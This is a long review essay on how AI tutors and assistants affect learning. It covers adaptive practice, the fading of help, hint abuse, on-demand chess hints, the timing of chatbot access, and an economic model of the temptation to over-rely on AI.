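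Right-or-wrong records are harder to interpret in programming. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that students rarely write a correct program on the first attempt, often because of small errors in punctuation or spelling. Knowledge tracing would therefore show that they never learn. The paper's system estimates how well a student starts, the highest level she could reach and how fast she improves. Some of the evidence comes from a language model, which estimates how many serious attempts she needed and whether she asked a chatbot questions to understand or just to get the answer. The system then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, assigns the first problem from the most promising one, and repeats the calculation after she has worked on it.

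Chung and colleagues tested the system in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot, which held back answers until the student had shown some effort. A randomly chosen half of the students received problems that the system selected, and the other half received a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The final exam was on paper, with no devices. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Beginners gained 0.215, while students who already had some Python skill gained almost nothing (0.008). The analysis excluded 277 enrolled students, including some who dropped out and some suspected of cheating, but the two groups lost students at similar rates.

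The trial is good evidence for matching practice to skill, but it did not test reducing help as skill grows, because the chatbot followed the same rules for everyone. It also did not compare the system's choice of problems with students' own choices, because no students could pick their own. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and the gain seems to have come from extra time and repeated attempts. However, students who put in more effort may have differed in other ways that raised their scores.

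### Who takes the help away

Fading means reducing help step by step as skill grows. In one common form, a student first studies a complete worked example, then gets one with the last step missing, then one with the last two missing, until she solves the whole problem alone. How quickly the steps are removed matters. In a 2005 dissertation that Kalyuga reviews, Jana Reisslein had engineering students learn to analyse electrical circuits in one of three ways. One group got examples with one more step missing each time, another got examples with one more step missing every second time, and the third went straight to solving problems.

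On a later test, students who knew little scored 1.30 standard deviations higher with slow fading of the examples than with fast fading, while those who knew more scored 0.47 lower. The software kept to its schedule whatever the students did, so each schedule suited only some of them. Surprisingly, for students who knew little, the advantage of slow fading over no examples was 0.51, smaller than its advantage over fast fading. Either fast fading was worse for them than no examples, or the groups of about 40 students were too small to give a reliable order.

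Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give a student. Giving her information can save her from pointless searching, but it can also take away work that would have taught her something. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the long debate in education between supporters of direct instruction and discovery learning as a dispute over this balance. It argues that neither side will turn out to be right in general, and that researchers should measure which level of help works best for a given goal and state of knowledge.

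Tutoring programs for school mathematics, such as the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, let students partly decide how much help they get. A student can ask for a hint at any step, and each further request brings a more specific hint until the last one states what to do. A student who followed the theory that help should match skill would go through many hints on new material, then reduce her own help as she improved by requesting fewer or none.

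Many students go straight to the last hint. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click too fast to read the earlier hints, then study the last one and do what it says. In one unit of the geometry program, Aleven and colleagues classed 36% of students' actions as hint abuse. The figure falls to 14% if a burst of rapid clicks counts as one action, so much of the 36% comes from counting each click separately. Other students keep guessing when a hint would help.

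Clicking through to the last hint can still be sensible, since it may be the easiest way for a student to get a worked example when she needs one (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008). On this view, how much she learns depends more on what she does next than on how fast she clicked. She learns little if she only copies the answer. But if she works out why the step is correct, she is studying an example, which suits beginners according to research on expertise reversal. The program records the same clicks in both cases, although a pause before she types the answer may help tell them apart.

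A program could teach students who use hints badly to use them better, and still leave the choice with them. Aleven, Roll and colleagues review their work on one such program, the Help Tutor, in *Help Helps, but only so Much* (2016). It gave students immediate feedback on how they sought help while solving problems. In a classroom study, the feedback led students to use hints more deliberately but did not help them learn more about the subject.

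One possible reason is that the Help Tutor taught the wrong habits. Roll, Baker and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* that it is still unclear which ways of seeking help are best. The hints may also have been too little use for better help-seeking to matter. The result weakens the hope that advice alone will make learner-controlled help as good as well-matched help. However, Bell and Kozlowski's adaptive guidance, which told trainees what to study rather than how to ask for help, did improve performance.

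Chung makes a stronger case for letting the system act first. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she argues that a chatbot that answers any question seems personalised, but learners often don't know their own level or what to ask.

A system can offer help unprompted without a detailed estimate of the student's skill. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that stepped in after each error and used questions to guide the student to the correct answer. Students learned more on the skills they practised, became more interested and felt less frustrated. They also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for part of the gain. Adding personalised explanations of their errors to generic ones made no detectable difference. Students who make fewer errors automatically get less of this kind of help. It also avoids the problem with assisted answers,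 because the tutor steps in only after the student has tried alone.

These studies don't compare a system's decisions with the learner's own, and few experiments do. Kalyuga reports one from 2006 by Ron Salden and colleagues in which trainees received tasks that suited them, chosen either by a program or according to their own preferences. Both groups did better than trainees given a fixed set of tasks, by 0.58 standard deviations, and the experiment found no difference between the two groups. In a pilot study by Gemma Corbalan and colleagues, also from 2006, a program selected several suitable tasks in dietetics and the learner picked one. These learners scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on the final test than learners whose program chose the task for them, and they found the work less demanding.

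Both experiments are small pieces of evidence, but they suggest that a good match matters more than who makes it. They also suggest that the program could rule out tasks that are far too easy or too hard and let the learner choose among the rest. Kalyuga adds that a program which decides everything gives learners no practice in regulating their own learning. A program could therefore hand over more decisions as learners improve, while also reducing its help.

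### When nobody fades the help

Many people who practise with AI have no system that reduces the help. Codeforces, a website where programmers solve problems and compete for ratings, has no effective way to stop them from using AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a style of practice that AI would probably produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick corrections after a failure.

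Yao then compared users who had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (for university teams) or the International Olympiad in Informatics (for individual school students) with users who had not. Contestants have to qualify for each final, and both are supervised and held without AI. Among users who had reached neither final, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. Their rating gain was about 18 points smaller for each standard deviation of difference in practice style, and the average gain was around 300 points. Among the finalists, Yao found no reliable relationship between practice style and improvement.

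Some finalists even seemed to benefit. Among those who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, finalists who shifted more towards the AI-like style had slightly higher team scores in the university finals. Each additional standard deviation of shift corresponded to about 0.12 more solved problems, compared with an average of 4.8. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

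The measure of AI use is the weakest part of this study. Practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and the difference in first-attempt success between newer and older users was largest on hard problems, where AI should have been least useful. Some of what looks like AI use may instead be a change in how people practise or who joins the site. The difference between finalists and others also depends partly on which finalists kept practising on the site.

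If the pattern is real, it has at least two possible causes. Qualifying rounds may eliminate people who let AI do their practice. Or people who expect to compete without AI may use it differently, asking it to explain or check their work while still writing the code themselves. Yao's data cannot separate the two explanations. If the second is right, an approaching test gives learners a reason to reduce their own use of AI help, much as people in Grinschgl and colleagues' experiment remembered more when they knew a test was coming.

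Yao also describes two studies that show why the kind of help matters as well as the amount. Chess players who trained with computers improved their ratings, but most of the gains went to lower-rated players, and those at world-champion level gained nothing. This fits expertise reversal fairly well. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so even a weak player still has to choose every move.

A three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers had a different result. An AI assistant improved the lawyers' drafts, but when they later worked without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, though more of them scored very well or very badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn lasting skills from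 AI-assisted work. A worked example shows a beginner how to reach an answer she can trust, but an AI draft may contain mistakes she can't yet recognise.

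## Help on request compared with help the system schedules

Two recent experiments tested whether people learn more if they choose when to get AI help, and they reached opposite results. Chess players who could ask for the best move at any time improved less than half as much as players who could not. University students who could question a chatbot throughout a study session did better on a test than students who had to read alone first.

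### A button that showed the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of online training at home. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, all had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger. Participants received $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes the training app, which had games against a chess program set to each player's level, quizzes, test games and a leaderboard.

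During training games, the app alerted players when they reached a position with an important move to find, but did not show them the move. After they played, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone received these alerts and explanations, but a randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

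Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that after 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Players with the button did better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up, even though they had to find every move themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap in learning remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later, so it was not just a brief disruption from losing the button.

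Players asked for about five moves a game in the first week and 11 a game in the last week, when they asked once every three to four moves. The harm came from requests in positions that were hard for the player but within reach. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Research on desirable difficulties would predict this, since people learn from effort only when they can make use of it. But the players chose when to ask, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison.

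Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. Lost practice could then explain about 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, or less if players learn less from each additional game. Most of the gap would have to come from what players did during their games.

Many players said in surveys that using the button made them feel they had accomplished less. When the researchers asked players who had the button what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% picked "no tips", the most common answer. Some may have wanted to remove a temptation. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) use a model of self-control in *Taking the Easy Way Out* to show that a temptation can leave even people who resist it worse off.

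Both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, so training with the button still seems to have been better than no extra training. But this comparison was not randomized, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of practice may be keener to improve than those who don't.

### Two changes in one button

In the INSEAD Knowledge article, Poulidis advises organisations not to give users unlimited control over AI help. But the button gave players a stronger kind of help as well as control, because players without it never saw the best move before choosing their own. Players with the button might have learned just as little if the app had shown them the best move every few turns without being asked.

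The experiment covered two of the four possible combinations:

| | Alert before the move, answer only afterwards | Best move shown before the player moves |
|---|---|---|
| App decides when | 64% gain | Not tested |
| Player decides when | Not tested | 30% gain, with the app's alerts as well |

A yoked group, who saw the best move whenever their partners with the button asked for it, would fill the upper right cell. If the yoked players also improved by only about 30%, that would mean the harm came from seeing the answers, and control mattered because it let players see so many. If they improved much more, something about choosing was harmful, perhaps the feeling of having given up. If they improved less, the players with the button had picked useful moments to ask.

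A company deciding whether to add such a button doesn't need to separate these effects. Users of ordinary chatbots also get control and complete answers together. The trial is strong evidence that this combination harms learning, but much weaker evidence against letting people choose when to get a hint.

The setting may also have added to the temptation. The app ranked players on engagement and performance, so those with the button may have been able to improve their rank by pressing it. Glessmer suggests that an assistant might do less harm in a task without such clear wins, where it offers things to consider instead of a correct answer.

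### A delay that was supposed to help

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a simple way to protect independent work by making students read before they could use an AI tutor. They analysed 334 students in a Berlin laboratory. All students first studied a short excerpt from an economics textbook and took a test on it to measure their starting level. They then had 25 minutes to study a second excerpt and immediately afterwards took another test, with 25 multiple-choice questions. Students earned €0.25 for each correct answer and could not take notes.

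The researchers randomly assigned students to study the second excerpt in one of three ways. One group had only the text. A second could also question a GPT-4-based chatbot, supplied with the course material, for the whole 25 minutes. A third got the same chatbot only after ten minutes of reading. Fischer and colleagues predicted before the experiment that the delay would help, because students with immediate access might turn to the chatbot too soon and read too little.

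Students who had the chatbot throughout scored higher than those who had to wait, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Compared with students who had only the text, those with the chatbot throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, too little to distinguish from no effect. The gap between the two chatbot groups was 0.21, with p = 0.066. If the delay made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about seven out of 100 such experiments. The result is good evidence that the delay did not bring the expected benefit, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

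Students with immediate access still read for 5.7 minutes on average before their first question, then asked more often as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot appeared, then fewer and fewer. Both groups asked a similar number of questions in total, about six and seven. Fischer and colleagues suggest that immediate access let students clear up confusion when it arose, while the others had to save their questions and read on without the answers.

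Students with immediate access may have done better because they asked for the kind of help that suits a multiple-choice test given minutes later. They seem to have requested relatively more summaries and memory aids and relatively fewer explanations of concepts, although both differences passed only a lenient statistical test. The study had no later test, so we can't tell whether the advantage lasted.

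Students were also wrong about the best time to ask. Those without the chatbot thought someone should read for about 17 minutes before using it, and those with it said about 15.5. The students who did best had waited less than six minutes. But the chess players thought they asked for too much help, and they were apparently right. People's beliefs about their own use of help are therefore not a reliable guide to whether they should have less of it.

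This experiment doesn't isolate control either. Both groups with the chatbot decided what to ask and, once they had access, when to ask it. The system set only the starting time, and didn't adjust it to how well each student understood the material. The group that waited also had ten minutes less with the chatbot.

### Physics hints without answers

In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues report two five-week trials of scheduled help and help on request at a high school in southwest China. The AI hints explained ideas and suggested a direction but left out the answer. Students received everything on paper because the school did not allow smart devices in classrooms.

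In the first trial, students marked the physics homework problems they had got wrong. Two days later, and again on the seventh day, students in two of the three groups received those problems to retry. One of these groups had AI hints for when they got stuck, followed by the workbook's answers. The other had only the workbook's answers, and the comparison group received nothing. Dai and colleagues call this arrangement compulsory use because teachers expected students to report their errors and use the materials, although students did so in their own study time.

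The second trial ran the next semester with the same year group. Students handed in problems they wanted help with and received a response the next day. One group chose the kind of help they received, and an algorithm chose it for another group. A comparison group had no such help.

The table shows effects on final exam grades, in standard deviations, compared with students in the same trial who received no help. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

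| Kind of help | Top third | Middle third | Lowest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, with AI hints and workbook answers | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.67* |
| Scheduled, with workbook answers only | −0.04 | −0.54* | 0.74 |
| On request, student chooses the kind | 0.38* | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| On request, algorithm chooses the kind | 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that weaker students need compulsory support and stronger students benefit from more freedom. The grades are consistent with that conclusion, but no students were randomly assigned between the two arrangements. The two trials ran in different semesters, each with its own comparison group. The first trial was also small, with 121 students in the analysis and 10 to 17 in each cell of the comparison.

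The AI may not have caused the large gain among the weakest students either. Those who had only the workbook's answers gained about as much (0.74), though their gain just missed statistical significance. Both groups had to return to problems they had got wrong, which one low achiever said in an interview was important but hard to do alone. The hints seem to have mattered more in the middle third, where students who had them did better than students with only the workbook's answers.

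Scheduled help may have had a drawback for stronger students. Among the top third, scores on a self-regulation questionnaire fell by 0.48 standard deviations with hints and 0.97 with only the workbook's answers. Dai and colleagues suggest that the returned problems interrupted study habits that already worked. AI was probably not the main cause, because scores also fell in the group without it.

The second trial comes closer to testing control, because both groups asked for help and differed in who chose its form. Of the 373 students assigned to the three groups, 266 provided complete data. Dai and colleagues describe the algorithm's choices as less effective because only the group that chose for itself had a significant gain in the top third. But the gains of 0.38 and 0.31 are much too close to show that one arrangement was better. Across all students, the average gain was slightly higher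 when the algorithm chose (0.11) than when students did (0.03).

The algorithm also had little to go on. It based its choice on how often and how recently a student had asked for help:

score = 3 × (2/3)^(number of days with requests) + the sum, over those days, of requests × (2/3)^(days since)

A student who asked about three problems yesterday and three today would score 1.3 + 2 + 3, or 6.3. Any score from 5 up to 10 brought only extra practice problems. A strong student working ahead and a weak student who understood nothing would get the same kind of help if they asked equally often. An algorithm with more information about students' skill might have done better than the students' own choices.

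Choosing the form of help seemed to affect how students saw their own learning. On a questionnaire about autonomy, which includes planning and managing one's own study, students who chose scored 0.27 standard deviations lower than the comparison group, while students whose help the algorithm chose scored only 0.04 lower. The decline was largest in the lowest third, at 0.38. Students in the choosing group got useful feedback only if they specified what they needed, which may have discouraged those who didn't know.

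That decline could also be due to chance. The trial compared each of two kinds of help with no help, on grades and on autonomy, in three achievement groups, for a total of 12 comparisons. If neither kind of help had any effect, an average of 0.6 comparisons would still look significant, and two were significant in the trial. Fewer than half the students with access used the system at all. Students in the lowest third made about 4.4 requests each over five weeks, which seems too few to cause such a large change in how they manage their learning.

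### Asking after the work is done

People can also ask for help after they have finished a task. *Who Benefits from AI* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,000 players on Lichess, a chess website where players can have a program analyse a completed game. The program rates each move and shows what would have been better. Because the site doesn't record who requested an analysis, the researchers looked only at games against chess bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request.

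Players requested an analysis after 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. Like Pridemore and Klein's trainee teachers, they looked for feedback more often when they had done well. Stronger players were more willing to have their losses analysed.

In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, an earlier account of the research, Riedl and Bogert concluded that feedback on successes lowers later performance and feedback on failures raises it. Both effects were tiny. Accuracy in later games was 0.05 points higher for each analysed loss and 0.05 points lower for each analysed win, on a scale where the average was 88 and the standard deviation 6.5. In the revised paper, they correct for who seeks feedback and when, and both effects fall to zero. They now conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the analysis.

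The correction relies on factors that affect how much people use the feature but don't otherwise affect their play. One was whether a player had ever requested an analysis before. Keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so this may not separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation. The estimate of zero is therefore uncertain too, but the study gives little reason to believe that analysing wins makes people worse at chess.

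Even a reliable finding of no effect on Lichess would not contradict the chess trial. In the trial, players could press a button for help on every turn instead of working out the move themselves. Lichess players asked for help only after they had chosen all their moves, so it could not replace their practice.

### Why the results differ

The studies compared help on request with very different alternatives. The table also includes an experiment with essays, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

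| Study | Could the help do the task? | Time with help | Help on request compared with | When the researchers tested people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulidis and colleagues, chess | Yes, it showed the best move | 12 weeks | Alerts at important positions | After training, and weeks later |
| Fischer and colleagues, economics | No, the task was to learn a text | 25 minutes | The same tutor after a ten-minute wait, or no tutor | At once |
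| Dai and colleagues, physics (second trial) | No, hints left out the answer | 5 weeks | No help | In the final exam |
| Contractor and Reyes, essays | Yes, it could write the essay | Up to 35 minutes | No AI | At once, and a week later |

Help on request did worse than alerts from a program that could identify the important positions. It did better than a fixed delay that didn't depend on what students had understood, though the evidence for that is weaker. Compared with no AI, it produced gains in two of the experiments and no overall change in the physics trial. These results are compatible because scheduled help can work better or worse than help on request, depending on how well the system times it.

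In Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait, for example 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request. The chess trial tested neither. The economics experiment is a reason to test such limits before adopting them, although its single ten-minute wait at the start is quite different from a short pause before each hint. Grinschgl and colleagues found that even a two-second wait made people remember more.

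It probably also matters whether the help can do the task for the learner. A chess player practises by choosing moves, so each move the system reveals takes away some of that practice. A student reading about economics can't have the chatbot learn the text for her. An explanation may save her effort, but it also gives her some of the knowledge she will need for the test.

Contractor and Reyes show that being able to get a finished answer need not harm the average user. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did. On tests taken without AI, the group with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later. Their essays from the second session, also written without AI, scored 0.24 standard deviations higher.

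The researchers classed 61% of the AI users in this experiment as working with the AI (mainly by asking for explanations), 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The students who had it do the work submitted better essays than the comparison group in the first session, but not a week later, when they wrote alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern. They also knew that a knowledge test would follow and that their pay depended on how well they did.

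Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logic puzzles, where each request revealed part of the answer. Participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for this and for initial ability. Someone who makes a serious attempt before each request may therefore lose little by asking often.

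Short studies can also miss habits that grow slowly. The chess players doubled their requests over 12 weeks, which a single session could not have shown. But more frequent requests are not always a bad sign, since students in the economics experiment also asked for help more often as they went on, and they did well.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial in a university course on mathematical proofs that lasted longer than one session and found no clear effect on learning. In the trial, 75 students got access to AI support earlier than 78 others. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, it scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 5.60 points to a gain of 0.66. The result rules out a large benefit on that exam, but not a moderate loss.

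Delay before the test can't explain the whole conflict. The advantage of immediate access in economics might have faded by the next week, but most of the gain in the essay experiment persisted, and the loss in the chess trial lasted for weeks.

### Whether skill protects people

Strong and weak chess players alike relied too much on the button, and the INSEAD Knowledge article reports that skill did not reduce the harm. In the physics trial, only high achievers clearly gained from help on request. Both results can be true because the chess study compared players who had the button with players who had other AI help, while the physics trial compared students who had help with students who had none. A strong chess player may have learned from the training and still learned less than she would have without the button.

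The chess program also adjusted to each player. Strong players faced stronger opponents, so they kept reaching positions they found difficult and had as much reason to press the button as beginners did. The physics students all took the same course, and the best of them probably found more of the homework easy. When they did ask for help, they got hints and still had to work out the answer.

School grades may also measure study habits as much as knowledge of physics. In interviews, five out of six students from the middle and lowest thirds admitted they had only glanced at the feedback or read the practice problems without trying them. High achievers worked through the material, and some made their own notebooks from it.

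Habits and motivation fit the results of the three experiments better than skill does. In chess, having the button hurt players less if they had spent more hours a week on the game before the trial. In economics, the AI tutor raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations among students who cared less about avoiding boredom, but by only 0.02 among those who cared more. Prior knowledge did not have a consistent effect. Its effect seemed to reverse in economics, where the tutor appeared to help students with low initial scores most, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

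If this is right, test scores alone are a poor basis for deciding who should control their own help. A better sign might be whether someone tries a problem before asking and works through the response afterwards. Software can partly observe these habits. But even good habits have limits, since the most motivated chess players still learned less with the button than without it.

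## Why people ask for more help than they think is good for them

The chess players who could press a button to reveal the best move did so more and more often, although many thought they were pressing it too often. According to the standard economic argument, the button could not have hurt them, because a player who would be worse off with help could ignore it.

This argument fails if declining a tempting offer takes effort, if people misjudge what the help does for them, or if getting help changes how much effort they expect a task to take. Only temptation fully explains why someone would ask for more help than she thinks is good for her. But misjudgment and changed expectations can lead to just as many requests, and they call for different remedies.

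### The cost of declining help

Economists Fudenberg and Levine model a junior researcher who repeatedly chooses between a short project and a long one. The short project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. The long project pays more, but only in the next period. While she is unskilled, she can work alone and become skilled by the next period, or she can hand the project to an AI, which succeeds more often but teaches her nothing. Once skilled, she always succeeds and doesn't use the AI.

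The model adds a cost of self-control, which grows with the gap between the best immediate payoff on offer and the one she takes:

payoff for the period = r − a × (T − r)² + discounted payoff in the next period

Here r is the immediate payoff she expects from her choice, T is the best immediate payoff available, and a is the severity of her self-control problem. An AI can raise T even if she never uses it.

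Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, a successful long project is worth 1.5 after discounting, and a is 0.8. Without AI, her most tempting option is the short project, with an expected payoff of 0.4. The long project has a later expected payoff of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the self-control needed to resist the short one subtracts 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, which leaves 0.472. If AI is available, using it has an immediate expected payoff of 0.8. Doing the long project alone still has an expected payoff of 0.6, but the self-control needed now subtracts 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.512, which leaves 0.088.

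| Choice while unskilled | Payoff if no AI exists | Payoff if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.400 | 0.272 |
| Long project, alone | 0.472 | 0.088 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.800 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.688 |

The long project is the better way for her to work alone without AI, but the short project is better when AI is available, even if she doesn't use it for either.

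Whether the researcher uses the AI depends on how much she values the future. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a payoff in the next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now. With these numbers, a skilled person earns 1 in every period, so working alone gives her a low payoff in the first period and 1 in every later period. Using the AI gives her 0.8 in every period. The next table shows her discounted average payoff over all periods, with the long project's value held at 1.5.

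| Discount factor | No AI exists | AI available, and she uses it | AI available, and she works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A researcher with a discount factor of 0.5 uses the AI and is better off for having it. If her discount factor is above about 0.73, she works alone, and at 0.9 she is slightly worse off than if the AI did not exist.

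At a discount factor of 0.7, she uses the AI because resisting it would be worse, but she would have been better off if it hadn't been available. With these numbers, this happens at discount factors between about 0.62 and 0.73. She understands her own interests and would rather not have the option.

### Four ways AI can change a person's choices

At 0.7, AI leads the researcher to give up the long project and have the AI do the short one, which Fudenberg and Levine call discouragement. At 0.9, in what they call reversal, she switches from the long project to the short one without using the AI for either, though she still becomes skilled.

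A researcher is "blowing off" when she stays with the long project but has the AI do it, so she never learns. This happens when she resists temptation more easily but doesn't value the future enough to learn. For example, a researcher with a discount factor of 0.7 would do this if the parameter *a* were 0.3.

In the fourth effect, encouragement, AI instead leads someone to learn who would otherwise have stayed unskilled. Suppose the long project is worth 5 and a is also 5, which makes temptation very hard to resist. A skilled person could always get 1 from the short project, and resisting that would reduce her payoff by 5, so she takes the 1. An unskilled person is tempted by only 0.4. She can work on the long project, earn 2 on average, lose 0.8 to self-control and keep 1.2. Without AI, she therefore prefers to stay unskilled. AI raises the temptation, so staying unskilled brings her at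 most 0.8, and if she is patient enough, she now prefers to learn.

She ends up more skilled but worse off, since her payoff falls from 1.2 to about 1. With these success rates, Fudenberg and Levine's sufficient condition for encouragement can hold only if the long project is worth more than 1/0.4 + 1/0.8, or 3.75. The example mainly shows that more learning doesn't prove an AI tool has made someone better off.

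The two ways of working alone can switch order only because the formula squares the self-control term. If that term were linear, the AI would reduce the payoff from both by the same amount. Even then, having an AI she never uses would make her worse off.

The model also has only one kind of AI, which does the whole project. It can't represent a tutor that gives hints, or a user who checks the AI's work and learns from it. It assumes that skilled people do better without AI, which is false wherever the AI outperforms them.

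People without a self-control problem can also have good reason to use AI heavily. Fudenberg and Levine show this with a version of the model in which skills can fade. If the researcher were skilled only half the time, she would succeed in about 70% of projects (halfway between 40% and 100%), which is less than the AI's 80%. Counting someone's requests is therefore not enough to tell whether she asks too often.

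### Charging for each request

Charging for help would make it less tempting. Fudenberg and Levine don't model a charge, but their formula can include one. Suppose each use of the AI costs 0.2, which reduces the payoff from the short project with AI to 0.6. The researcher with a discount factor of 0.7 now works alone, and her average payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.81 because she no longer gives in. Someone with a discount factor of 0.3 still uses the AI and loses 0.2 each time.

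A delay could have the same effect, since temptation in the model comes only from immediate payoffs. If the AI's results arrived in the next period, T would fall back to 0.4. But a period in the model lasts as long as a short project, so a designer cannot use the model to determine whether a delay of 30 seconds is enough.

Wu and colleagues tested two prices for AI help in their logic-puzzle experiment. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents while help was available. Of the 124 people in the analysis, 43 could buy help for 0.1 points a request, 39 could buy it for 0.18 points, and 42 had no AI. People offered the lower price averaged 6.67 requests in 20 minutes, and those offered the higher price averaged 3.33. The extra 1.2 cents per request seems to have halved the number of requests, but requests varied so much between people that the difference was statistically significant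 only by a lenient standard.

Such a small price may have mattered because it changed the profit from buying a whole answer. Each request revealed the position of one of six objects, so five requests for different objects were enough to work out all six positions. Five cheap requests would cost half a point and leave half a point of profit, while five expensive ones would leave only a tenth of a point.

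People with no AI improved most and people with cheap help improved least, but the evidence for that order is weak. Final solving times are somewhat better evidence that charging for help protects learning. In the last round, when nobody had help, people who had paid the higher price took 87 seconds per puzzle and those who had paid the lower price took 112, with similar accuracy.

Reducing the number of requests may be the wrong goal. Wu and colleagues also measured what they call solo share, the fraction of her time on a puzzle that a person spends working before she first asks for help. If she works alone for 60 seconds on a puzzle that takes her 100 seconds, her solo share is 60%, and if she never asks, it is 100%. Her overall solo share is the average across puzzles.

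Wu and colleagues estimate that each extra minute people worked alone before first asking for help in the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solving later. The evidence barely rules out the possibility of no relationship, and people chose when to ask, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. The measure also counts time spent staring at the screen as work and leaves out any thinking after the first request.

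If working alone is what matters, charging for each request is a crude remedy, because it discourages a request made after five minutes of effort as much as one made after five seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest delaying help or encouraging a first attempt instead, though they tested neither.

Their experiment could also offer a rough check on Fudenberg and Levine's theory. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did. If resisting temptation takes effort, these 33 should have found the puzzles harder or less pleasant than equally able people who couldn't buy help. A fair test would have to account for the fact that the 33 chose not to buy it.

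### When people can't tell good help from bad

People may also ask for too much help because they overestimate how much it helps them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. The paper distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps directing the reasoning.

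The researchers ran three experiments with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a confident explanation.

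In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of those where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

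The 80% figure overstates how much judgment people gave up. Many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer on their own, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought about the puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

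Consulting the chatbot may have been a reasonable decision. It was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, more than people without it. Based on these results, access would have raised average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, if people followed it as readily as they did in the experiment. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

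People lacked a way to tell the good answers from the bad. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. The older research on learner control found a different error, which was that people failed to notice what they had not learned. Both errors can make help look more useful than it is.

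In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% among people without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often. Payment and feedback together therefore made people more selective, which a general warning to distrust AI might not do.

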